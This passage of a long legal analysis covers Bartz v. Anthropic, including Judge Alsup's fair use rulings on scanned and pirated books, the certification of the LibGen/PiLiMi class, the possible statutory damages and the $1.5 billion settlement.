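This is a fair reading of the evidence he had, but other parts of his order are less reassuring. When he compared Anthropic's library with Google's, he wrote that Anthropic's had no internal controls on access and use, and he later noted that "hundreds of engineers" could make copies from it. The first remark came in his discussion of the pirated books, but the scans were in the same library. An author's right to sue over leaked copies would also be of limited use once strangers were trading her novel.

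### Does the paper book have to go?

Many people think the ruling means that a company must destroy each book it scans. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had to do this because only one copy may exist before and after the scan. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, got the same impression from the order but was not confident that destruction was strictly required.

Willison's caution is justified. Keeping the print book would not automatically make a scan unlawful, because Alsup relied on *Sony* and Google Books, where the copying was fair even though it increased the number of copies. But much of his reasoning would no longer apply. He could not say that one copy had replaced another, leaving no surplus, and in his final weighing he gave the destruction of the print book as one of two reasons for finding fair use. A company that kept both copies would need to justify the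 second, perhaps by showing, as Google did, that it needed the scan for a search tool.

The other reason was that Anthropic had not redistributed the files. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2025) stressed the same two facts in its advice to AI developers. A company that shared its scans with customers or other AI firms would look more like Napster. Selling the paper book after scanning it would also be hard to defend on Alsup's reasoning, because the company and the buyer would then both have the book, though only one of them had bought it new.

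Alsup's narrower reason would not apply to a company that borrowed library books to scan them, as Google did, because the company would have no permanent copy to replace. It would have to show that the scanning served some other fair use.

### Used books pay no royalties

A cautious company therefore has a legal reason to destroy the books it scans. In 2026, second-hand dealers began to report large, unusual orders. *Destructive scanning and the ‘fair use’ doctrine* (Hyland, 2026) describes bulk orders at two bookshops in County Galway for books on subjects as obscure as marriage litigation in medieval England. Fortune (2026) reported that several Dutch antiquarian booksellers received a bulk request by email and dismissed it as spam or a scam.

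The buyers are hard to identify because some online marketplaces hide their names. TechSpot found no direct confirmation that particular AI companies were behind the orders. Anthropic told the BBC that none of its programmes "buy and destroy rare or antiquarian books", according to Fast Company Middle East. That statement doesn't cover ordinary used books, which made up much of what Anthropic bought for the central library.

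Authors earn nothing from these sales, and the money goes to the dealer. A writer normally gets a royalty when a shop sells a new copy, but the first sale doctrine lets the buyer resell it without paying her again. In Fine Books & Collections' *Thoughts on Bookselling in the Age of AI*, one bookseller said that 80 per cent of the books the business had sold to bulk buyers had been listed online for 15 or 20 years. Most would otherwise have gone to charity or into a skip.

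Anthropic argued in its defence that it did not necessarily owe the authors anything for a copy, because it could have borrowed their books or bought them second-hand. Alsup did not dispute that a used copy would have been lawful. He answered that Anthropic had downloaded pirated copies instead, and that buying the same titles later did not excuse the downloads.

If Anthropic bought its print copy of *The Feather Thief* second-hand, Johnson earned nothing from that sale, just as he earned nothing from the LibGen download. But somebody had once bought that copy new, and Anthropic took it out of circulation when it scanned it. The LibGen download added a copy that nobody had paid for and left the pirated file online for others to download.

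## The pirated library

Anthropic asked Alsup in its motion for summary judgment to treat its downloads from Books3, LibGen and PiLiMi as the first step in training Claude. If he had agreed, the authors would have had almost nothing left to take to trial. He refused, and found that all four fair use factors counted against Anthropic on the pirated library.

### Anthropic's case for a single use

Anthropic made this argument in its original motion and, after losing, at greater length in a July request for an early appeal. The July motion (Anthropic, 2025) began with section 107, which refers to the purpose "of the use" and does not direct courts to split a use into steps. Anthropic argued that downloading, storing and training were parts of one activity, because a company has to collect text before it can train a model on it. It also said that it had no other product or mission the books could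 plausibly serve, and that there was no evidence that any employee had read any of them.

It also explained why a company might keep files it was not using. Engineers cannot tell which books will improve a model until they have collected and tested them. Methods for preparing text keep getting better, so engineers may want to reuse the original files for the next model or to compare an old method with a new one. A company that deleted its files after each round would have to download them again, and authors who later sued might accuse it of destroying evidence.

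Courts had excused similar copying before. Besides *Sega v. Accolade*, Anthropic relied on *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), in which the same appeals court ruled for Connectix, which had repeatedly copied Sony's software to find out how the PlayStation worked. The court excused the copying even though Connectix might have made more copies than it needed, and it did not ask whether Connectix had discarded them. In its May brief on the Google Books cases, Anthropic quoted the view of the appeals court in those cases that "both the making of the digital copies" and their use in a search tool were fair.

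Anthropic thought it made no difference that the files came from pirate sites. None of the four factors mentions where a copier found the work, and everyone who pleads fair use has copied without permission. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the appeals court accepted Google's fair use defence for its image search, although Google had copied some pictures from websites that had no right to show them.

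The company also thought its motives were irrelevant. For the purposes of the motion, it accepted that it had acted in bad faith. But the Supreme Court has doubted whether bad faith has any role in fair use, and in Google v. Oracle (2021) it repeated a remark that copyright is "not a privilege reserved for the well-behaved".

Finally, Anthropic said that it could have stocked even a separate library without paying the authors, by borrowing books or buying them second-hand.

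This is a strong argument, and in *Kadrey* Judge Chhabria accepted much of it when he judged Meta's downloads by their ultimate purpose of training a model.

### Why Alsup found a second use

At the May hearing, Alsup said he was inclined to find the initial pirated copies unlawful and the training fair use, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models*.

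In his June order, Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reasoned that Anthropic had acquired the books to have them available for "any number of further uses". Anthropic had kept books after deciding never to train on them again, it had pirated others that it never trained on, and its engineers had made copies for other purposes.

At the hearing, the authors questioned whether anyone could pirate a book just because he said he wanted to review it on Amazon, now or someday. Alsup put the question to Anthropic's lawyer, who agreed that a person could not claim a research purpose and then "take any textbook you want". To find out whether someone had downloaded a book only to review it, the lawyer would ask, "did the person keep the copy afterwards?" Anthropic failed its lawyer's test because it had kept its copies. Alsup quoted the exchange in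 the August order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

#### The evidence for a general-purpose library

In the July motion, Anthropic pointed out real problems with the evidence Alsup had cited. The plan to "store everything forever" came from a 2024 document about buying and scanning print books, written about two years after the last pirate download. According to the sentence before it, the books' data would be used across all models. Alsup had applied the phrase "general purpose" to the library, but in the original it described a model, and the document did not contain the word "library".

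Much of the rest came from Tom Turvey, who joined the company in 2024 and ran the book-buying project. He was testifying about purchased books when he spoke of a "research library", and he agreed under oath that building this library was "one and the same" as training language models.

These corrections weaken Alsup's account of what Anthropic intended when it downloaded the pirated books in 2021 and 2022, but they do not explain why it kept the files after it stopped training on them. If training was the only purpose, Anthropic had no further use for files its engineers would never train on again.

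In an August reply supporting its request for an appeal, Anthropic (2025) said it used the LibGen books to run a "recitation checker", a filter that helps stop Claude from producing copyrighted text. It counted this as part of developing its models and said it would have submitted evidence about the filter earlier if the authors had argued that there was a separate library.

The filter could have helped Anthropic at trial. In a footnote to the June order, Alsup distinguished training from uses that require keeping a copy permanently, such as a plagiarism checker. A recitation checker does nearly the same job. But the explanation also confirms that Anthropic used the books for something besides training. It does not account for the PiLiMi files or show why the company had to get its LibGen copies from a pirate site.

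Alsup had enough evidence to deny the motion even without the "forever" document, because at that stage he had to draw reasonable inferences in the authors' favour. A company that keeps millions of books after it has stopped training on them may well want them for something else. A jury that heard about the filter might have drawn a different inference.

#### Is keeping a book a use?

Anthropic also objected that keeping books available for later is not really a purpose. It said Alsup should have asked what the later uses were, and that the only use the evidence showed was developing language models.

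The objection exposes a tension in Alsup's reasoning. He relied on the objective test in *Warhol* to reject the argument that Anthropic's plan to train on the books excused every download. But whether the copies were a library kept for unknown future uses also depends partly on Anthropic's plans.

His answer is most convincing if having a book counts as a use in itself. Someone who buys a reference book pays to have it available, even if she never opens it. Anthropic got the same benefit from the pirated files without paying. Alsup seems to have seen it this way, since he called the pirated copies "a substitute for paid copies".

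Anthropic complained that Alsup had raised the library on his own initiative, and the authors' wording gave that complaint some basis. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz book authors oppose Anthropic's summary judgment motion on fair use* (2025) reported in April that they had called the downloading a separate use, but according to Anthropic, the authors' brief never mentioned a library. Alsup replied that both sides had cited cases about "library-building", and that Anthropic's own opening brief had described collecting the works as a step before training.

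### How he answered the earlier cases

Alsup thought that the Sega and Connectix decisions supported the authors. Accolade had bought Sega's game cartridges, and Connectix had allegedly bought its copy of Sony's software. Each company then made more copies only to work out how to make compatible products. The appeals court excused those extra copies because it did not want to put an "artificial hurdle" in the way of a fair use, such as by holding an engineer liable for rebooting her computer. Alsup wrote that neither decision gave a copier an "artificial head start" by excusing the first copy as well.

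He distinguished the Google Books cases in a similar way. The university libraries already had authorised copies of the books, and Google made each scan for a particular fair use. Google and the libraries also took great care to secure the scans with technical measures and contracts, whereas Anthropic's library had no internal limits on access.

Google's image search copied pictures only as thumbnails and used them at once. It picked up pirated pictures incidentally, because it was indexing the whole web. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), another search engine copied full-sized pictures but deleted them as soon as it made its thumbnails. Anthropic, by contrast, sought out pirate collections and kept complete books.

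The two sides disagreed most about *Texaco*, in which an oil company's researchers had photocopied journal articles to keep in their offices. Anthropic said that those researchers had copied articles to read them, while it had copied books to train a model. Alsup called this "a fast glide over thin ice". Like Texaco, Anthropic had copies that it never put to any transformative use, and Texaco had at least paid for the journals in its library. Alsup had been less sure at the hearing, where he said that *Texaco* might not be on point because Anthropic had used the books directly to create its models. Anthropic quoted that remark to him in July.

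These differences are real, but it is less clear that they decided the earlier cases. Accolade and Connectix had both bought their first copy, so the appeals court did not have to rule on a company that had not. The court mentioned that Arriba deleted its full-sized pictures, but Anthropic was right that it did not make deletion a condition of fair use. Alsup and Anthropic were both extending these decisions to new facts, and the appeals court could reasonably have agreed with either.

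### Bad faith was not the ground

When he ruled against Anthropic, Alsup wrote that bad faith was "not the basis for this decision", although he also wrote that the company "stole" books and that "piracy was the point".

The law here is unsettled. The Supreme Court once said that fair use presupposes good faith, and the appeals court above Alsup had applied that statement. The justices have since expressed doubts about it, and in *Warhol* they told judges to look at the objective use. The appeals court had not yet reconsidered, so Alsup followed *Warhol*.

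Anthropic's motives therefore mattered only as evidence of what it had done. What Dario Amodei wrote about avoiding a "slog" and what Turvey's team told booksellers about a research library helped show that the company was acquiring a library and why it had not paid for one. Alsup added that bad faith would matter later, in deciding whether any infringement was wilful and how high the damages could go.

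The distinction holds up if one imagines that Ben Mann sincerely believed LibGen had licences for all its books. Anthropic would still have acquired five million copies without paying for them and kept them for whatever it might need, so Alsup would have reached the same conclusion on the first factor.

### All four factors against Anthropic

**Purpose of the use.** Under this factor, Alsup treated the library as a separate use from training and held that it was not transformative. Anthropic used the pirated files in place of books it could have bought. This is consistent with his ruling on the scanned books, where he allowed each scan because it replaced a print copy that Anthropic had bought and then destroyed, whereas the files from LibGen did not replace purchased copies.

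**Nature of the work.** The second factor counted against Anthropic for the same reason as it had with the training copies.

On the amount taken, Alsup wrote that if the purpose was to acquire every possible book in case some proved useful, "almost any unauthorized copying would have been too much".

In August he used this factor to attack the rule that Anthropic wanted from the appeals court. He said the rule would let a company pirate as many books as it liked and keep them indefinitely, provided it trained on some part of the collection. He also said that many of the books, and possibly most, had contributed nothing to training.

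Anthropic's point about testing is a partial answer. A developer has to test some books that it will later reject, and a fair reading of "reasonably necessary" would allow for that. But the need for testing would not justify copying books that nobody tested or keeping those the company rejected.

**Effect on the market.** The pirated copies "plainly displaced demand for Authors' books — copy for copy", Alsup wrote. Anthropic had argued that Claude did not replace anyone's books, that it could not have bought some of the other texts it used, and that the loss of a single sale was too small to count. Alsup answered that the downloads had replaced sales even if Claude had not. The authors' books had been on sale, and Anthropic later bought them. He also rejected the argument about the size of the loss, because courts must consider what would happen if such conduct were generally allowed. He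 again cited the lawyer's statement about textbooks, that free copying by anyone with a research purpose would destroy academic publishing.

"Copy for copy" probably overstates the authors' losses. Anthropic would not have bought seven million new books in 2021 and 2022 without access to the pirate libraries, and many of its files were duplicates. Alsup's better point is that a general rule letting anyone with a plausible plan for a fair use take a free copy first would reduce publishers' sales to reviewers, researchers and AI companies.

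Alsup dismissed the argument that Anthropic could have borrowed the books or bought them second-hand, because Anthropic "did not do those things". He was right, since a court judges the copying that took place. Those cheaper lawful options would have been more relevant to how much money the authors lost.

### A company that downloads, trains and deletes

Alsup also put forward the broader view that pirating a book is "inherently, irredeemably infringing" if the copier could have obtained it lawfully, even if the copier immediately uses the file for a transformative purpose and then discards it. He did not base his decision on that view, because Anthropic had kept its files in a permanent library.

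Suppose a small company downloads 10,000 novels from LibGen, all of them sold in bookshops, trains a model on them, and deletes the files the same week. On the broader view, the company loses because it could have bought the novels.

The company has a much better case on the ground that Alsup actually used, because it has no library, no unused books and nothing for its engineers to draw on later. It would also pass the test that Anthropic's lawyer proposed at the hearing. It could say that downloading really was just a step in training, and it would probably win the first and third factors.

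The company still might not win overall. It has taken 10,000 novels without paying for them, so Alsup's reasoning about lost sales also applies to it. His distinction between companies that start with a purchased copy, as Accolade did, and those that don't applies too. A judge could follow his narrower reasoning and still find that the fourth factor outweighed the others.

The broader view is somewhat logical, because a company needs the text of a novel to train on it but does not need to get that text from a pirate. Anthropic said that no market existed for digital books in the quantity it needed. Its later purchase of millions of print books suggests that it could have obtained the text without such a market, though more slowly and at much greater cost.

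But as a fixed rule, the broader view is hard to reconcile with section 107. The four factors are supposed to decide whether the download was unlawful, so a judge cannot begin by calling it theft or "inherently" infringing. Alsup's reasoning would have been stronger if he had said that the availability of a lawful copy counts heavily against the copier under the third and fourth factors.

Even Alsup's broader view covers only books that a company could have obtained lawfully. He contrasted Anthropic's case with two in which courts found fair use. In one, critics of a cult quoted its training manual, which only trainees bound to secrecy could get. In the other, an author illustrated a history book with drawings of photographs that were not for sale or loan. A developer who downloaded a book that no shop or library could supply would therefore have a fair use argument that Alsup did not reject.

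Few AI developers would fit the example of the small company, because they test books before choosing among them and train new models on much of the same material. A company that wants the novels again next year must either keep the files, which begins to look like Anthropic's library, or make new copies from LibGen. The narrower ground therefore helps developers less than it first appears to.

### Why buying the book later was no cure

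Anthropic later bought print copies of many of the books it had pirated. Alsup wrote that this would "not absolve it of liability for the theft", but it might affect the amount of statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of actual loss.

The reproduction right covers each act of copying. Someone who downloads a pirated film in March and buys the disc in June owns the disc, but she still had no right to make the March copy. Likewise, Anthropic's print purchases gave it rights in those particular paper books. It then replaced each book with a scan, so the purchase could not also justify a file the company had downloaded years before.

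A different rule would also give companies little reason to pay up front. They could download everything, see which books proved valuable, and buy copies only if an author sued.

Anthropic's later purchases of print copies could still have helped it with the jury. Anthropic suggested that it had already compensated copyright owners by paying full price for those copies. In the July class order, Judge Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California left open whether the jury could hear that argument. If it could, he thought, the price Anthropic paid might also help show what it would have paid in the first place.

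### What he decided about liability

Alsup's formal ruling in June was narrow. He denied Anthropic summary judgment on its claim that "the pirated library copies must be treated as training copies" and set a trial. The authors, unlike those suing Meta, had not asked for a ruling in their favour on the downloads.

His statement in the July class order that Anthropic "is liable for all pirated copies" was much broader. It applied whether or not the company had trained on a copy or later bought and scanned the same book. Yet in the same order he allowed that fair use might "recur as an issue at trial". The two statements are inconsistent, because a company that is already liable has no fair use defence left to present.

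In its August reply, Anthropic called the first statement incorrect. A week later, Alsup confirmed that the company could still present its defence at trial, including its claim that there had been only one use.

Anthropic had therefore failed to establish a defence for the pirated library, but neither Alsup nor a jury had made a final finding of liability. Its prospects were poor because, to win, it would have had to persuade jurors that it had downloaded and kept all the books to develop its models, and then persuade Alsup to give that purpose more weight than he had in June. Even then, it might have lost if he had adopted his broader view at trial.

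Anthropic tried to get a ruling from the appeals court first. The authors replied that the fair use questions were "fact-bound" and that the company was trying to skip the normal process, as MediaPost's *Anthropic Presses For Fast Appeal In Copyright Fight* reported. Alsup refused permission to appeal on 12 August 2025, according to Merchant & Gould.

He also left several kinds of copy undecided. These included the copies that engineers had made from the library for purposes other than training, and any that Anthropic might have used in its filtering software, which neither side had directly raised. They also included any passages from the authors' books that the company had picked up by copying book reviews, academic papers or blog posts.

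### Three pirated copies of *The Lost Night*

Andrea Bartz published her novel *The Lost Night* in 2019. Anthropic downloaded it from all three pirate libraries and later bought and scanned a print copy. Alsup's orders apply to each copy as follows:

| Copy of *The Lost Night* | Position after Alsup's orders |
|---|---|
| Books3 file, early 2021 | Fair use defence rejected on summary judgment; not covered by the class action |
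| LibGen file, June 2021 | Fair use defence rejected on summary judgment; covered by the class action |
| PiLiMi file, July 2022 | Same as the LibGen file |
| Print copy, bought later | Lawful purchase |
| Scan of the print copy | Fair use, because it replaced the print copy |
| Any copies made to train models | Fair use |
| Any copies made from the library for other purposes | Undecided |

The PiLiMi file is surprising because Anthropic's engineers had tried to download only what was missing from their LibGen collection. They may have downloaded a different file of the same novel. Alsup did not say which of the files, if any, went into a training set. He found that at least one book by each author had passed through every stage from the library to the finished model, but did not identify the books.

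The three downloads would not have tripled the damages, because the Copyright Act allows only one statutory award per work in a single lawsuit. At trial, Anthropic could have tried to reduce that award by pointing to the print copy. But it did not start its book-buying project until 2024, about three years after it downloaded the Books3 file.

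## The class action and the size of the possible damages

Anthropic had pirated six books by Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson. The legal maximum was $150,000 a book, so the three writers could have won at most $900,000 on their own. Judge Alsup's order of 17 July 2025 let them sue on behalf of other copyright owners too, which raised the possible damages to tens of billions of dollars.

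### Three proposed classes

The authors proposed one class for books Anthropic had taken from Books3, another for books from LibGen and PiLiMi, and a third for print books it had scanned. To get a class certified, they had to show that the questions its members shared outweighed those that differed from book to book, and that a class action would work better than separate lawsuits. Anthropic objected that it would be hopelessly difficult to establish which books it had downloaded and who owned the copyright to each one.

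Alsup rejected the scanned-books class because he had already held that the scanning and the training were fair use. Engineers had made other copies from the scans, but the authors had too little evidence about those copies to support a class.

Alsup did not certify a class for Books3 because its files were badly labelled. The collection had no catalogue, so the only clue to a book's identity was its filename, and one file was called just "math". Of the 196,640 files, 1,284 were empty and about 3,750 more held only part of a book. In its July order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the authors' expert had no convincing way to identify so many books quickly. Alsup thought a method might exist, but he would not make the owners of books in the other two collections wait for it.

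LibGen and PiLiMi had proper catalogues, which Anthropic had also downloaded. LibGen's catalogue listed each book's title, author, publisher and ISBN, along with a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. An expert could compute the hash of a file Anthropic held and look it up in the catalogue. Ben Mann had pointed out the ISBNs and hashes to his colleagues.

An Anthropic employee swore that the company had never used this information to identify particular books. Alsup replied that a jury could weigh that testimony once for the whole class. Anthropic's expert also found ten files, out of five million from LibGen, that contained no book.

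The authors' expert, Ben Zhao, proposed a second check for books that the catalogue had mislabelled. His software would take the full text of a known book, drop every sentence shorter than ten words and compute a code for each remaining sentence. It would then look for those codes in Anthropic's files. Matches throughout a file would mean it was probably the same book, while a few matches close together would suggest another book that quoted it.

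Alsup certified only the LibGen and PiLiMi class, so whether an owner was included depended partly on how well the pirates had kept records. The class excluded Johnson's *To Be a Friend Is Fatal* because Anthropic had taken it only from Books3. It also excluded three of the writers' books that Anthropic had scanned but not pirated, which left five of the nine books in the lawsuit.

### From seven million files to 482,460 books

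Alsup made the class conditional on a list of the books it covered, which the authors had to file by 1 September. To qualify, a book from LibGen or PiLiMi had to meet three conditions:

1. It had an ISBN, the number that identifies a particular edition, or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent, which many self-published books use.
2. Its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication.
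3. The owner had registered it before Anthropic downloaded it, or within three months of publication.

Most of the seven million files did not yield an eligible book. About three million were duplicates and 2.5 million were not in English, according to The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Portal Goes Live*. If those groups did not overlap, about 1.5 million files remained, and the other conditions removed roughly a million of them. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement FAQ* explains that many books had never been registered or had been registered too late, and that foreign editions often lacked an ISBN, a US registration or both.

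The dates also excluded some authors who had found their books in The Atlantic's database of LibGen titles, because the magazine compiled it in March 2025 and Anthropic had made its copies in 2021 and 2022. Publishers Weekly's *Authors, Publishers Await Answers as Anthropic Hearing Approaches* reported a warning from the Association of American Publishers that any book published or registered after July 2022 was definitely excluded. The warning was slightly too strict about registration, because a book published in June 2022, downloaded in July and registered in August would still have met the three-month rule.

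The final Works List had 482,460 books, or about one for every 15 files. The list is probably close to complete, at least by the court's criteria. *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), by the authors' lead law firms, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, points out that Anthropic could have added about 17,000 books without paying more, but did not. Anthropic had good reason to add any that qualified, because the settlement protects it only from claims over books on the list.

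### Why registration mattered

A writer owns the copyright in her book as soon as she writes it, but registration affects how much money she can recover for infringement. An owner who proves infringement can claim her actual losses and any profits the infringer made from her work. If she registered in time, she can instead choose statutory damages, which do not require proof of loss. Section 412 of the Copyright Act generally rules out statutory damages if the infringement began before registration, unless the owner registered within three months of publication.

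Suppose LibGen had two novels, each on sale as a $12 ebook, and only one author had registered her copyright. If she won, she could normally expect at least $750. The other author would have to prove her loss, which might be the price of one ebook, or somehow show how much of Anthropic's profit came from her novel.

Alsup wrote the registration rule into the class definition so that every member could claim statutory damages and nobody would have to calculate the losses on each book. The purpose of the five-year rule was to spare the authors from having to prove hundreds of thousands of copyrights one at a time. When an owner registers a book within five years of publication, courts presume that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate are true.

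These rules made the case manageable, but they excluded many people whose books Anthropic had copied in the same way. Several Italian publishers and others later asked for a wider class. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, refused in her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). She noted that owners of books missing from the list could still sue Anthropic. But for an owner who cannot claim statutory damages, a lawsuit over one book would usually cost far more than it could bring in.

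### What a jury could have awarded

The jury would first have had to determine Anthropic's state of mind. Statutory damages ordinarily range from $750 to $30,000 per work. If the infringement was wilful, meaning that Anthropic knew it was infringing or was reckless about it, the maximum would have risen to $150,000. If Anthropic proved that it had reasonably believed its copying was fair use, the minimum would have fallen to $200. Jurors would then have chosen an amount within the range, considering the actual harm and how much it would take to deter others.

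Each book earns one award, however many copies the infringer made and however many people share the copyright.

The table shows these amounts multiplied by the roughly 482,000 books on the Works List, and by the five million books that Anthropic used in its warning to the court.

| Level of award | Per book | 482,000 books | Five million books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for an innocent infringer | $200 | $96 million | $1 billion |
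| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $362 million | $3.75 billion |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $14.5 billion | $150 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.3 billion | $750 billion |

Anthropic warned of damages of "$150,000 times [five] million books" when it opposed the class, before Alsup had set the eligibility rules. MediaPost reported that the company still spoke of "hundreds of billions of dollars" after he had set them. To reach even $200 billion, a jury would have had to award the maximum for more than 1.3 million books, nearly three times as many as the list eventually contained. Nobody had finished counting the books yet, so Anthropic could not be sure of a lower figure, but its warnings turned out to be far too high.

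A maximum of $72.3 billion was still alarming. It was 200 times the ordinary minimum, and the law gave jurors wide discretion to choose an amount in between.

### Was the class fair to Anthropic?

Anthropic argued that the threat of "ruinous" damages made a class action unfair. Alsup answered that the appeals court above him had already rejected that argument in *Bateman v. American Multi-Cinema* (2010), a case about a cinema chain that printed too many digits of customers' card numbers on their receipts. Under that decision, a judge may not refuse to certify a class because the defendant might owe an enormous sum. Congress had chosen the amounts, and Alsup wrote that a company could not gain "impunity" by copying more books.

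He was right that the size of the claim was no reason to deny a class. But his answer does not settle whether $150,000 would be a reasonable penalty for copying a $12 ebook, especially when multiplied by 482,000. The class order made ruinous damages possible but did not make them likely, because jurors could later choose a low figure and judges could reduce an excessive verdict.

#### Who owns a book?

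Anthropic's objection about ownership was more practical. It said that a court would have to examine contracts and registrations for every book in the class. Graeber's *The Good Nurse* shows how complicated the rights can be. His American publisher had the exclusive right to reproduce it in English, while Italian and Czech publishers had translation rights and film companies had bought a series of options.

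Alsup avoided much of this by limiting the class to owners of the reproduction right. He included both the legal owner, often the publisher, and the "beneficial" owner, typically an author who has given up the right in return for royalties. The result would bind both. Anthropic would pay once for each book, and the owners would divide the money. Anyone who claimed a payment would have to swear to their ownership and notify everyone else with an interest in the book.

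Alsup expected few ownership disputes because authors and publishers are "in business together", and cited his fifty years of experience. Anthropic complained to the appeals court that experience was no substitute for a rigorous analysis. The objection had some merit, because even the lead plaintiffs had ownership problems. Bartz and Johnson had transferred their rights to their own companies, so Alsup would not let them represent the class themselves and appointed the companies instead. But Anthropic had not shown that serious disputes were common, and Alsup could have dissolved the class if they had become unmanageable.

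#### Was the case rushed?

Anthropic also accused Alsup of hurrying the case so that he could retire. In his August order, he admitted that he hoped to stop hearing cases around the end of the year, but he had not moved the trial date since the start of the case.

This answers the accusation about his motives better than the complaint about timing. Even if the authors filed their list on 1 September, only three months would remain to notify hundreds of thousands of owners, give them time to leave the class and prepare for trial. Under the settlement, the administrator was still mailing first notices on 1 December, the day the trial was due to begin, and owners had until 9 February 2026 to opt out. A settlement involves extra steps, so the comparison isn't exact, but Alsup's timetable was very tight.

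### The unfinished appeal

A party usually has to wait for a final judgment before it can appeal, but Rule 23(f) of the federal rules lets it ask the appeals court to review a class certification order immediately. On 31 July, Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to review the order in this case.

One ground for such a review is that the order would be a "death knell" for the case, meaning it would effectively end the case whatever the merits. In a motion to pause the lawsuit, Anthropic (2025) said the class order might force it to settle however strong its defence was. It described itself as the smallest of the companies being sued over the same collections of books. It also argued that the order was plainly wrong and raised new questions about copyright class actions.

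Some writers supported Anthropic. Authors Alliance (2025), a nonprofit for authors who want their work to be widely available, told the Ninth Circuit that Alsup had rushed his decision. It warned that Anthropic would probably settle and that important questions about authors' rights and AI would never get a proper answer. Alsup thought writers who were happy for Anthropic to use their books could leave the class and license them for free.

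Anthropic risked going to trial before the Ninth Circuit decided whether to hear its appeal. It told Alsup that such decisions usually took about three months, and sometimes more than 120 days. The 120th day after 31 July was 28 November, three days before the trial. On 11 August, Alsup refused to pause the case. Anthropic then filed an emergency motion with the Ninth Circuit, asking for a pause by 2 September, before notices could go out to as many as seven million people, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Emergency Appeal to Delay AI Copyright Trial* (2025).

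The authors filed their opposition to that motion on 25 August, the day the two sides signed a binding outline of a settlement. IPWatchdog's *Anthropic Settlement with Authors Could Set an AI Industry Precedent* (2025) reported that Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit on 26 August to put both its appeal request and its emergency motion on hold. The Ninth Circuit had not ruled on either, so it did not review Alsup's class order.

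### Why Anthropic settled

The two sides held several mediation sessions from late May but could not agree. After Alsup ruled on fair use and certified the class, they tried again with another mediator, the former federal judge Layn Phillips, and reached a deal 39 days after the class order. That order was probably the main reason they settled, though the fair use ruling had also made each side's position clearer.

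Anthropic's win on training did little to help it against the class action, because the class was suing over the downloads, and Anthropic's defence of the downloads had already failed once. Randy McCarthy, a lawyer quoted by IPWatchdog, thought a settlement became likely once the dispute was about pirated material.

The company also faced a real risk of the higher damages allowed for wilful infringement. Jurors would have seen messages in which its leaders discussed avoiding the trouble of licensing books, and would have heard that Mann knew Books3 was unauthorised. Alsup saw no evidence that Anthropic's state of mind had varied from book to book, so one finding of wilfulness could have raised the maximum award for the entire class.

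Even a 2 per cent chance of the worst outcome, a $72.3 billion verdict, represents an average cost of more than $1.4 billion, close to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay. That calculation leaves out smaller verdicts and the possibility that a court would reduce a very large one.

Anthropic also could not count on an appeal to rescue it, because a defendant that loses at trial usually has to post a bond to stop the winner from collecting the money during the appeal. Anthropic said the bond might be large enough to destroy the company. Alsup thought this argument piled "assumption upon assumption" and said that if the company lost heavily, it would be because "what it did wrong was also big". Transformer's *Anthropic’s piracy could make its copyright battle existential* judged it possible but unlikely that the case would destroy the company. Even an unlikely disaster can be worth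 paying to avoid, especially for a company that depends on investors.

Between the class order and the deal, Anthropic gave the authors 54,782 documents, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser said. By then the authors had also questioned many of its cofounders and the people who had torrented the books. The deadline for gathering facts and submitting expert reports was four days after the deal. A trial would have made much of this evidence public and led to a final judgment, after which the authors could have appealed the training ruling that Anthropic had won.

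### What the authors risked by refusing

Alsup wrote in *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that the authors had a strong case on the downloads but could not be sure of winning. At trial they would have lost the benefit of the doubt they had on summary judgment. Anthropic could have presented evidence about its filtering software and called engineers to explain why they kept the files. It could also have pointed out that Judge Chhabria had taken a more favourable view of Meta's downloads.

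Winning might not have brought them much money either. A study their lawyers cited found that the most common statutory award in copyright cases was $750 per work. At that rate the class would have received $362 million, about a quarter of what Anthropic agreed to pay. To beat the settlement, the authors would have needed a verdict of more than about $3,100 a book. The evidence of deliberate piracy made that realistic, but jurors might have thought it a lot for a file that replaced one ebook sale.

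The class was also at risk. The Ninth Circuit might have agreed to review Alsup's order and overturned it, or disputes over ownership might have led him to dissolve the class. The authors could then have continued with their own claims, but Alsup thought that few other owners could afford to sue Anthropic alone. If the class had gone to trial and lost on fair use, every member who had not opted out would have received nothing and been bound by the result.

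## The settlement and what authors received

The Daily Journal reported that Anthropic and the authors announced a settlement on 26 August 2025 without disclosing its terms. On 5 September they signed the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), which required Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the files it had taken from LibGen and PiLiMi. In return, the owners of the books on the Works List would give up their claims over how Anthropic had acquired and copied those books up to 25 August 2025.

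Anthropic did not admit liability in the settlement, and the class members did not concede that its torrenting, scanning and training were lawful. As far as the law allows, nobody may use the settlement to prove liability in another case, so an author who sues Anthropic over a book outside the settlement will have to prove her case from the beginning.

### Two judges, two approvals

A class settlement binds people who took no part in negotiating it, so a judge has to approve it twice. Preliminary approval lets the lawyers send the deal to class members. After hearing from them, the judge decides whether the deal is fair, reasonable and adequate.

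Judge Alsup did not approve the settlement at the first hearing, on 8 September 2025, because he wanted more details first. The two sides had agreed on the amount but had not finished the list of books or the claim form, and they had left a working group to advise on claims from several owners of the same book. Alsup was also worried about the number of "add-on" law firms seeking a share of the fund, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*, a post on a watchdog blog for writers.

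Alsup secured at least one change that helped class members. Under the signed agreement, the authors' lawyers would have collected their fees as Anthropic paid money into the fund. At the first hearing, the lawyers promised to collect only as money went out to class members. Alsup gave preliminary approval on 25 September and explained his reasons in an October opinion. He also added a sentence to the class definition clarifying that it covered only listed books.

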